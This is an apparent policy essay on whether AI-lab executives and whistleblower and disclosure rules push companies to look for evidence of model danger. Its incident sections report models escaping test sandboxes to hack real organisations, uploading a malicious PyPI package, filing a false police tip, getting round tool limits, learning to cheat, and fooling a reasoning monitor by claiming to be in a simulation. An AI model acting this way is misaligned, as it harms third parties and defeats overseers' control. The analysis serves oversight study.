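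Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. The executives who approved it can't later say that this never occurred to them. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of its assessment of sabotage risk.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises leadership on whether to release it, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Staff can soften a result when they decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, because they make a "holistic judgment" rather than a calculation. Leadership can also reject the group's advice. It isn't entirely clear who does the testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported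 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained.

OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as showing the least a model can do, and has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it couldn't rule the danger out. If it always did this, weak tests could become much less appealing, because they would not let an officer avoid the safeguards. But OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution", and doesn't promise to do it every time.

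### How staff can go around their managers

A tester who sees a result disappear can report it internally through a separate channel. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients.

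Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, record its findings, and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including rejected ones, and must hear promptly about any that turn out to be true and involve a serious safety risk. If the updates left out rejected reports, an executive could hide a warning from the board by declaring it unfounded.

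However, this channel is for breaches of the policy. A tester who thinks everyone followed the procedure but still made a reckless decision may have nothing to report, and a policy that relies so much on judgement is hard to break. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after a dispute over exit agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company. Employees can use an anonymous hotline, and under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a warning from an employee can also start an incident investigation. The company first decides whether the event counts as a safety incident and how serious it is, which gives somebody another chance to play the warning down.

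A non-disparagement agreement forbids employees from criticizing the company, while a confidentiality agreement forbids them from sharing its secrets. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that such an agreement exists. It makes no similar promise about confidentiality agreements. A former tester could therefore say publicly that the company was careless, but a confidentiality agreement might still stop them from publishing the evaluation that proved it.

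In the US, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people report a suspected violation of law by giving a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. This only helps a little with dangerous models, because releasing one may not violate any law.

### What California makes officers read

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must give certain employees an anonymous way to report either a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response.

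The company must also share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once each quarter. It doesn't have to share a report, or its response, with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

This stops an officer from avoiding the reports and then claiming that nobody mentioned a problem. Lawyers who replaced the reports with a vague summary would also take a risk, since the act requires companies to share the disclosures themselves. But the reports may come too late. If a tester reports a danger on 5 January, the directors might not read about it until the end of March, after the company has released the model. And an officer who never hired any testers will get few reports.

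SB 53 also forbids companies to retaliate against employees who take such concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. Companies can't use contracts to prevent these disclosures either. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of law.

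Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most types of critical safety incident involve actual harm, so finding out that a model can break into a corporate network does not count as one. But the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model.

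A developer must report an incident in which a model deceives it to get around its controls, even if no harm results, when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The rule doesn't apply to tests designed to bring out such behaviour. Without this exception, a successful test for deception could trigger a report to the state, which would give officers a reason to order fewer tests. But if the same behaviour turns up in the logs of ordinary work, the developer has to report it, so an officer who wants to avoid reports still has a reason not to search the logs.

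Similarly, large developers must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The act limits this loophole by requiring each company to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses these risks.

A company can be fined for breaking that framework, so it matters which document counts as the framework. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, while its more ambitious *Preparedness Framework* describes practices that may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so the promise to give 200 employees the full Risk Report, for example, may not be enforceable under the act. Both companies could still be penalized for materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic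 risks.

### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 required each large developer to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to SB 53. SB 53 calls for "internal governance practices" but doesn't require companies to name anybody.

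Developers in New York have 72 hours to report an incident. Under the 2025 bill, this period began when the developer learned of the incident or of "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had happened. Hochul's office summarised the amended rule as 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred. The first wording would make it harder for a company to delay a report by putting off its conclusion, because the 72 hours would start once it had the facts.

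The amended act doesn't include whistleblower protections like California's, but it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already requires the top executives of the banks and insurers it regulates to sign an annual statement about cybersecurity, so it has some experience holding named people to account.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the closest of these instruments to the UK banking regime. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to defining who is responsible for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, "across all levels of the organisation". The Code describes one way to do this:

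| Responsibility | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risks | A committee of the board or another independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run the activities that create them, such as research or product development |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | At least one executive who does not run those activities |
| Checking that it is adequate | An internal or external auditor, for example |

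This arrangement addresses the problem of an officer who wants the launch and also controls the test. The head of research must still manage the danger, but another executive with no product to launch must monitor how well that is done. Anthropic made its chief science officer the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, which fits the second row better than the third, though the company may have given the monitoring job to someone else.

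The Code's signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and evidence that people use the internal reporting channels and that managers act on the reports. These signs would help distinguish a company with few problems from one whose staff have learned not to mention them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can see signatories' full frameworks, so it may know the names of responsible executives, which the public versions leave out.

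### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 sets out four layers of control. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Mascellino, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Their signatures don't make them personally liable. Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

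The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to "empower an internal team" to check that the monitoring works (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). An outside auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board would receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and outside auditors.

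The last commitment could help a bad result reach the board. If the auditors report directly to the board, the chief executive can't decide what the directors hear. But under the accord, the auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a company intended to run every hacking test with a small token budget, an auditor could confirm that it had done so.

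The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House said that by 31 December the companies would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors, and announce how and when they planned to introduce the technical controls. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees have a softer deadline, since companies "will aim" to have them meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

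Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore hire an auditor in December and release several models before its board received the first audit. OpenAI has also begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

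### Who pays for a breach

| Instrument | What must reach the top of the company | When the company must report an incident | Who pays for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff reports and the company's responses, at least quarterly | After discovering it | The developer, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Left to the company's governance practices | Within 72 hours | The developer, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
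| EU Code and AI Act | Enough for a board committee or similar body to oversee the risks | After becoming aware that its model was involved | The developer, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Reports from control teams and auditors | No duty | Nobody |

The fines all apply to companies, and the American ones are very small for a business with billions of dollars in revenue. An officer could still face personal liability under general law, for example for fraud or for failing to oversee the company. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, so that state's rule against ignoring red flags applies to their directors and officers.

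California's quarterly reports could deliver these red flags to people who would rather not see them. Suppose three employees report in the same quarter that a manager keeps cancelling biological evaluations. The directors and officers will have those reports on file, and a shareholder's lawyer may later ask what each of them did in response. That gives them a good reason to ask why the manager cancelled the evaluations, but it also gives an officer who fears the lawyer's question a reason to want fewer such reports. SB 53 forbids that officer to punish the employees who write them, but it doesn't set a minimum number of staff assigned to look for dangerous capabilities.

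## What labs did when warnings and incidents came in

Several times in 2026, AI companies searched for evidence of their own models' misbehaviour and published what they found, sometimes before the victims had noticed. This is evidence against a simple version of strategic ignorance, in which nobody at an AI company looks for bad news. But no executive is known to have faced a personal penalty in any of these cases, so they are only indirect evidence about whether personal accountability makes people look for problems.

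### A search that began with a competitor's accident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic started searching its own logs two days after the disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

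The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice network to retrieve hidden data. They were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

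Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day the search began and identified all three break-ins the next day. It contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached first hadn't noticed the break-ins, so those incidents might never have become known if Anthropic hadn't looked.

Anthropic had looked much less carefully in the preceding months. The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and the company accepted that it could have found the problem sooner through live monitoring or a more thorough reading of the logs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that staff had generally run automated checks on only a sample of evaluation logs, after the fact. An officer who wanted to miss break-ins could have chosen the same method and defended it as normal practice, though there is no sign that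 anyone chose it for that reason.

The July search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September. Staff had found it in August while assembling logs for the evaluation group METR, which had not yet begun its independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

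Anthropic came to see the incidents as more serious after investigating further. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers want. It based this partly on the models' written reasoning, where they kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and would risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that the third model stopped once it recognised a real target, but when researchers re-ran that situation, the model usually kept attacking.

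By the end of July, Anthropic had published a report with a fairly reassuring explanation, which gave it a good opportunity to stop investigating. It continued instead, and withdrew the explanation. This is probably the strongest evidence in any of these cases against the prediction that companies avoid damaging knowledge.

Anthropic also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, added a live monitor that can block an action before it happens, and asked its partners to check that each test environment is sealed. Staff tried a different kind of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, on the old incidents. It missed the PyPI attack because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true, so even an honest officer relying on that monitor alone would not have learned of the attack.

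Anthropic described its approach as a "blameless postmortem", a review meant to find causes rather than someone to punish. That is nearly the opposite of naming an accountable executive. It may have helped embarrassing findings spread quickly, although a company's description of its own culture is weak evidence of this.

Outsiders found one set of failures first. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI attack, had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October.

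### A false murder tip and 20 visa forms

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The report describes how models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around the limits of their tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

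Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it used the police tip form to report seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that draws on TechCrunch and the BBC, the model's instructions banned logins, purchases and personal data but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip landed in a spam folder (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026).

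In a separate incident, a model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that all were incomplete and that the department processed none.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it contacted those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during hacking tests | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | 27 July |
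| A fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October |

The gaps between the incidents and their discovery suggest that Anthropic found the last two by searching old logs. The murder tip was seven weeks old when the company published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. That search may not have covered the tip, or Anthropic may have passed over it as too minor.

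Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". For the first 72 days, no one at Anthropic is known to have been aware of the tip. The company told the police about nine days after finding it. The police gave the date of that report as 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, while Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete.

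Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police found no sign of a breach but still thought it serious that an AI system had posed as somebody who knew about a murder. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic's first search gives his view some support, since it missed a break-in that surfaced only when the company prepared files for outsiders.

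### Does a duty to disclose reward searching?

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded the same day. It said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) and noted that it left the penalties unclear. The force began work a week later with a similar message, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

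Under the statement, companies are supposed to disclose incidents but don't have to search for them. Philadelphia police heard about the tip after 81 days, and even perfect compliance would have shortened that delay by only nine days.

A duty like this can also discourage companies from searching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that searching old logs costs a company 0.5 and has an even chance of turning up an incident. Disclosing the incident costs 4, in repairs and bad press. If a victim or a journalist finds it first, the company loses 10, but outsiders find only one incident in ten. A company that doesn't search then expects to lose 0.5, while one that searches and discloses expects to lose 2.5.

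That company would search only if outsiders were likely to discover more than half of all incidents, or if the search were worth more than 2 to it for another reason, such as preventing a repeat. If it could fix the fault and say nothing, the search would need to be worth only 0.5. Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem with mandatory disclosure of product risks. In practice, outsiders may well be unlikely to discover an incident, since two of the hacked organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins and the police had a false tip sitting in their spam folder.

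The task force also warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the effect of that warning depends on when the delay starts. If it starts when the company finds the incident, there is no penalty for looking late or never looking. Counting from the incident itself gives companies a reason to monitor their models continuously, but it also means that anything found in a search of old logs would already be late. Someone considering such a search might prefer to delete the logs, unless another rule required the company to keep them.

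However, a disclosure duty helps when a company already knows about an incident. In May, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google didn't disclose this until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, so other developers couldn't learn from the incident in May. Google says the model stopped each time.

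Disclosure by one company can also prompt searches at others. Anthropic looked for its break-ins because OpenAI had published an account of its own. A rule that slightly discouraged each company from searching might therefore still increase total searching if it led to more disclosure. I doubt this effect would last, because a tenth disclosure would surprise competitors much less than the first.

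The government may have noticed this incentive problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an undated article from a software vendor, says that the task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If so, companies would lose less by disclosing and have more reason to search. In the example above, if the loss from disclosure fell from 4 to 1, a search would need only 0.5 in other benefits to be worthwhile, the same as if the company could keep quiet.

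### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, after running more tests to find out whether the model had reached that level. An officer trying to avoid this result could have limited the testing. But the officer would have struggled to claim ignorance by then, because OpenAI had announced in July that its models had hacked a real company. In the liability model's terms, a court was already likely to treat an ignorant officer as if they had known.

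The Critical rating has not kept the Astra line off the market. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An officer has less reason to avoid finding a dangerous capability if the company can add safeguards and still sell the model.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI also announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

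The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

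To judge who is right, outsiders would need to know exactly what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had told them they could share. A company can have good reasons to protect information even from an evaluator it trusts. For example, a detailed description of how a model gets past a safeguard would help attackers if it leaked.

But the dismissals, even if justified, could discourage warnings. A colleague with a worrying test result might not be sure whether the rules allow her to discuss it with METR. If she knows that three people lost their jobs over something similar, but not exactly what they did wrong, she may ask a lawyer first or wait for someone else to raise it. An executive can then end up hearing less bad news without having asked for less.

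California's whistleblower protections might not reassure her, because METR is a private organisation and isn't among the recipients that SB 53 covers.

In November OpenAI announced agreements that let METR and three other organisations carry out assessments inside the company. This gives evaluators an approved way to get information, which should leave less to each employee's judgement. The agreements don't show whether staff have become more reluctant to disagree. A fall in internal reports after October would be worrying, but could also mean there were fewer problems to report. Repeated anonymous staff surveys would be more informative.

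### Staff fears and a delayed training run

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

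If this is accurate, people at both labs have looked and found something alarming. Employees who talk to journalists may be more worried than those who don't, so it is hard to tell how widely their colleagues share the concern. But the article makes ignorance a much weaker excuse for senior executives at either company, who can dispute what the employees said but can't plausibly claim that nobody raised it.

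Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent outsiders from misusing the models, but outsiders could learn less about them, since Anthropic's Risk Reports can leave out the biological risks of internal models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

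Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

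Amodei held up a valuable product without an accident to force the decision, which is roughly what supporters of personal accountability would hope for. But he was acting on risks the company already knew about, not looking for new ones. The delay may also achieve less than it seems to. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, perhaps partly because smaller-scale research continues. That estimate doesn't measure what the security staff might find or fix in six weeks.

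### Why they looked

Tsetis predicts that leaders with personal exposure will worry about dangers that aren't on any checklist. Anthropic's widening search looks like that kind of worry, but there is no sign that personal exposure caused it. The White House order can't explain the search, because the order came more than two months later. California's duty to report critical incidents had applied since January and may have contributed, although it doesn't require labs to search through old tests.

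Reputation is a better explanation for the timing. Once OpenAI had published its account, customers and journalists were bound to ask other developers whether their models had done the same, and it would have been embarrassing to answer that they hadn't checked. Anthropic also needs to run hacking tests before it can release new models, so it had a commercial reason to find out whether its test environments leaked.

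Some of Anthropic's staff plainly care about the problem too. In February, months before the break-ins came to light, the company threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. It also temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These are the company's own claims, but they describe expensive decisions that no regulator is known to have ordered.

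Anthropic also has an unusual reason to publish bad news. It wants governments and companies to agree to slow AI development, and in its September report it gives the difficulty of testing models as one reason to do so. A damaging finding about its own models therefore supports its policy argument. A developer that campaigns against regulation would lose more by publishing the same finding, so Anthropic's openness is a poor guide to how others will behave.

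Even at Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated alerts about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Staff had been producing environments faster than they could vet them, so overwork is a more likely explanation than a wish not to know. An accountable executive could still be at fault for allowing the backlog.

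These cases are weaker evidence than the patent bans for the other prediction, that people avoid knowledge that could be used against them. Google stayed silent about an incident it had already found. The OpenAI dismissals might reduce the flow of warnings, but the reason for them is disputed. The cases do suggest that labs look hardest for problems after a scare. Anthropic's July search followed OpenAI's accident, and OpenAI's extra tests of Astra followed a sign that the model might be close to Critical. There is less evidence about how hard either company looks when nothing has gone wrong.

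### Failures that leave no record

Every case here became public because somebody looked, noticed or talked. Cases in which everyone avoided finding out would be missing, so we can't tell from the number of disclosures how common strategic ignorance is.

We can't tell which company is safest from the number of incidents each one publishes. Suppose one lab has 10 incidents in a year, checks half of its logs and finds five. Another has 20, checks 5% of its logs and finds one. If both publish everything they find, the second lab looks five times safer although it had twice as many incidents. An executive whose bonus depended on having few reported incidents would have an incentive to check fewer logs.

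To compare the companies fairly, outsiders would need to know how many logs each one kept, what share it searched, what it searched for, and how often the search caught incidents planted as a test. Anthropic published some of these figures, including the 141,006 runs and the 481 million transcripts. It could search these records only because it had kept them. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the January break-in by the time OpenAI's accident gave it a reason to look.

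## Rules that make it safer to look than not to look

An officer who skips a test usually faces a penalty only if something later goes wrong and somebody can prove what the officer knew. Lawmakers can change this by punishing the failure to look, by making people pay for harm regardless of what they knew, by protecting those who report what they find, or by giving the information to people the officer can't silence. Other industries have tried each of these, so there is some evidence about how they fail.

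### Punishing the failure to look

A duty to inquire legally requires a person to find out about risks, and they can breach it even if no harm follows. In the liability model, which uses invented numbers, a proper test costs the officer 0.3, and skipping it costs nothing when the law punishes officers only for what they knew. The expected penalty for skipping the test must therefore exceed 0.3 to make testing the less costly choice. If regulators act only after a disaster, the penalty itself must be above 6, because a skipped test leads to disaster only one time in twenty. If inspectors catch one skipped test in five, a penalty just above 1.5 is enough, and even an officer with modest savings can pay that. But if a weak test also satisfies the duty, the officer can comply for 0.06, including the cost of fixing the few dangers it finds.

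Australia has one of the broadest duties of this kind. Under a model work safety law that every state except Victoria adopted between 2012 and 2022, company officers must exercise due diligence. This includes taking reasonable steps to keep their knowledge of safety up to date, understand the hazards of the business, and make sure the company has processes for receiving and acting on information about those hazards. Officers must also check that these processes are used. Prosecutors can bring a case without an accident, and courts can convict an officer without convicting the company. An AI officer who never funded a safety team would clearly breach a similar duty, although the wilful blindness doctrine would probably not apply to that officer.

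New Zealand has a similar law, and a court there has applied it to the head of a large organisation. Tony Gibson ran Ports of Auckland when a falling container killed a stevedore, Pala'amo Kalati, during a night shift in 2020. In 2024 a judge convicted Gibson of failing to exercise due diligence, and the court later fined him NZ$130,000. The port had safety managers and rules about keeping away from working cranes, but Gibson had not done enough to find out whether night-shift workers followed the rules. An AI executive who reads that every model has had a cyber evaluation, but never asks how hard the testers tried, makes much the same mistake.

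The duty can also protect officers who look. In 2024 a New South Wales court acquitted Mitchell Doble, a transport company director prosecuted over a forklift accident. He had put competent people in charge of safety, received regular reports and gone to meetings about them. The case shows directors that asking questions is a good defence.

The Australian law's effect on behaviour is less clear. Deaths at work have become rarer since 2012, but they were already falling. Prosecutors usually wait for an accident even though the law doesn't require one, and they have mostly charged directors of small companies, who are often on site and easy to connect to the hazard. New South Wales and Western Australia do at least ban insuring officers against these fines.

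The US nuclear industry has a more precise duty, with deadlines. 10 CFR Part 21 requires companies that run reactors or supply their safety equipment to evaluate a possible defect within 60 days of discovering it, or send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission an interim report. If the evaluation confirms a substantial safety hazard, staff have five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who then has two days to notify the commission. An AI version could require a company to evaluate any specific warning from a tester within 30 days, and in any case before release, so that the officer could not leave it unanswered until after the launch.

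However, the 60 days begin only when somebody completes the document that first identifies the problem, so a slow author can delay the deadline. The commission can also fine an officer personally only for "knowingly and consciously" failing to notify it, so officers still gain some advantage from not knowing. Compliance has also been patchy. In 2011 the commission's inspector general reported that the operators of more than a quarter of US reactors did not normally report defects under the rule unless the defect had caused an event they had to report anyway.

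### Oversight in Delaware and online

Delaware's duty of oversight already covers the directors and officers of OpenAI and Anthropic. It comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, in which a judge held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. In 2015, products from the ice cream company Blue Bell caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had seen worrying test results for years, but the board had no committee on food safety and didn't regularly discuss it. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders go ahead with a claim that the directors had breached their duty of oversight. The directors' ignorance didn't help them, because the main evidence against them was that the minutes recorded no discussion of food safety.

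In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers have this duty too. They must try in good faith to gather information about their own area and report red flags to their superiors. The case concerned David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, but the same reasoning would cover an AI company's head of safety. A few weeks later the judge dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings once they heard them.

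Directors can still satisfy the duty fairly easily. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so even a poor reporting system usually defeats a claim that the company had none. Judges also look for a violation of the law. In 2022 a judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, whose hacked software updates had exposed thousands of customers, partly because the directors had not let the company break the law. Releasing a dangerous AI model may not be illegal either, although California's SB 53 now imposes some legal duties on large developers.

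Even a successful claim may cost the directors little. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing's directors settled an oversight claim for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The money went to Boeing because shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 uses a named manager for a much narrower purpose. When Ofcom, which regulates online services, demands information from a social media company or search engine, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for complying. If the company commits an offence by not complying, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it can go to prison for up to two years. Being named doesn't make the manager liable for everything that happens on the platform.

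Ofcom can also require a company to generate information it doesn't already have. For AI, this could be more useful than the prison sentence. A regulator with the same power could order an evaluation that an officer had avoided, and the officer would take a serious personal risk by ignoring the order. But somebody at the regulator would first have to think of the evaluation, and know enough about testing to reject a poor one.

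### Making people pay whatever they knew

Under strict liability, ignorance of a risk is no defence. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable if the tiger hurts anyone. The idea gained more support in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip and the visa applications.

Some of the best evidence that this kind of rule improves safety comes from accidents at work. US employers pay for most workplace injuries through workers' compensation, whoever was at fault, and large employers pay higher premiums if they have more accidents. *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi, 1989) estimated that deaths at work would be at least a fifth more common without workers' compensation. The study measured deaths, though, not whether managers investigated more. Workplace accidents are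 also common enough for an insurer to learn which employers are careless, while an AI catastrophe might happen only once.

Strict liability could make people at AI companies less afraid of writing things down. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect countless court cases about AI that draw on a "historic paper trail". Under a negligence rule, an engineer's worried email may decide the case. Under strict liability, victims don't need the email, because they only have to prove that the model harmed them. But they may still want it to claim punitive damages, which American courts award for especially bad conduct. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford, whose own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous. If courts can still award punitive damages for known dangers, companies will have some reason not to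 learn about those dangers, even under strict liability for compensation.

Kahn mentions three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could discourage open models, and it could push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that is liable for everything customers do with its model has a reason to control how they use it. For example, it might sell its own accounting software instead of letting accounting firms build on its model. Eastland expects fights over who should pay when a model causes harm.

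Open models are a harder case. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers. The developer earns little from each user and can't stop an attack, so liability for every misuse could end open releases by companies with much to lose. Supporters of this liability could reply that developers shouldn't give away a model that is too dangerous to insure. That seems right for a model that can break into corporate networks by itself, but a small research group might also stop publishing harmless models because it can't afford to defend a lawsuit.

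A hosted model leaves records on the developer's computers, while an open model may leave evidence only on the attacker's, so victims of an attack with an open model may never learn which model the attacker used. Strict liability would in theory expose open developers to enormous damages, but few would actually have to pay. The developers with the most assets would probably respond most to the threat.

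No developer can pay for an unlimited disaster. Insurance could help if insurers inspected companies before covering them, but *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addresses a similar problem in the US nuclear industry. Reactor owners buy insurance and promise to contribute to a shared fund if any reactor has a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that level. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at many times that amount.

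*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier AI companies jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards and review incidents. If Google had to help pay for OpenAI's accident, it would want to know how OpenAI tests its models. Rivals are among the few outsiders who could immediately recognise a weak evaluation. But they might agree on standards they can all easily meet, or hide their methods from each other.

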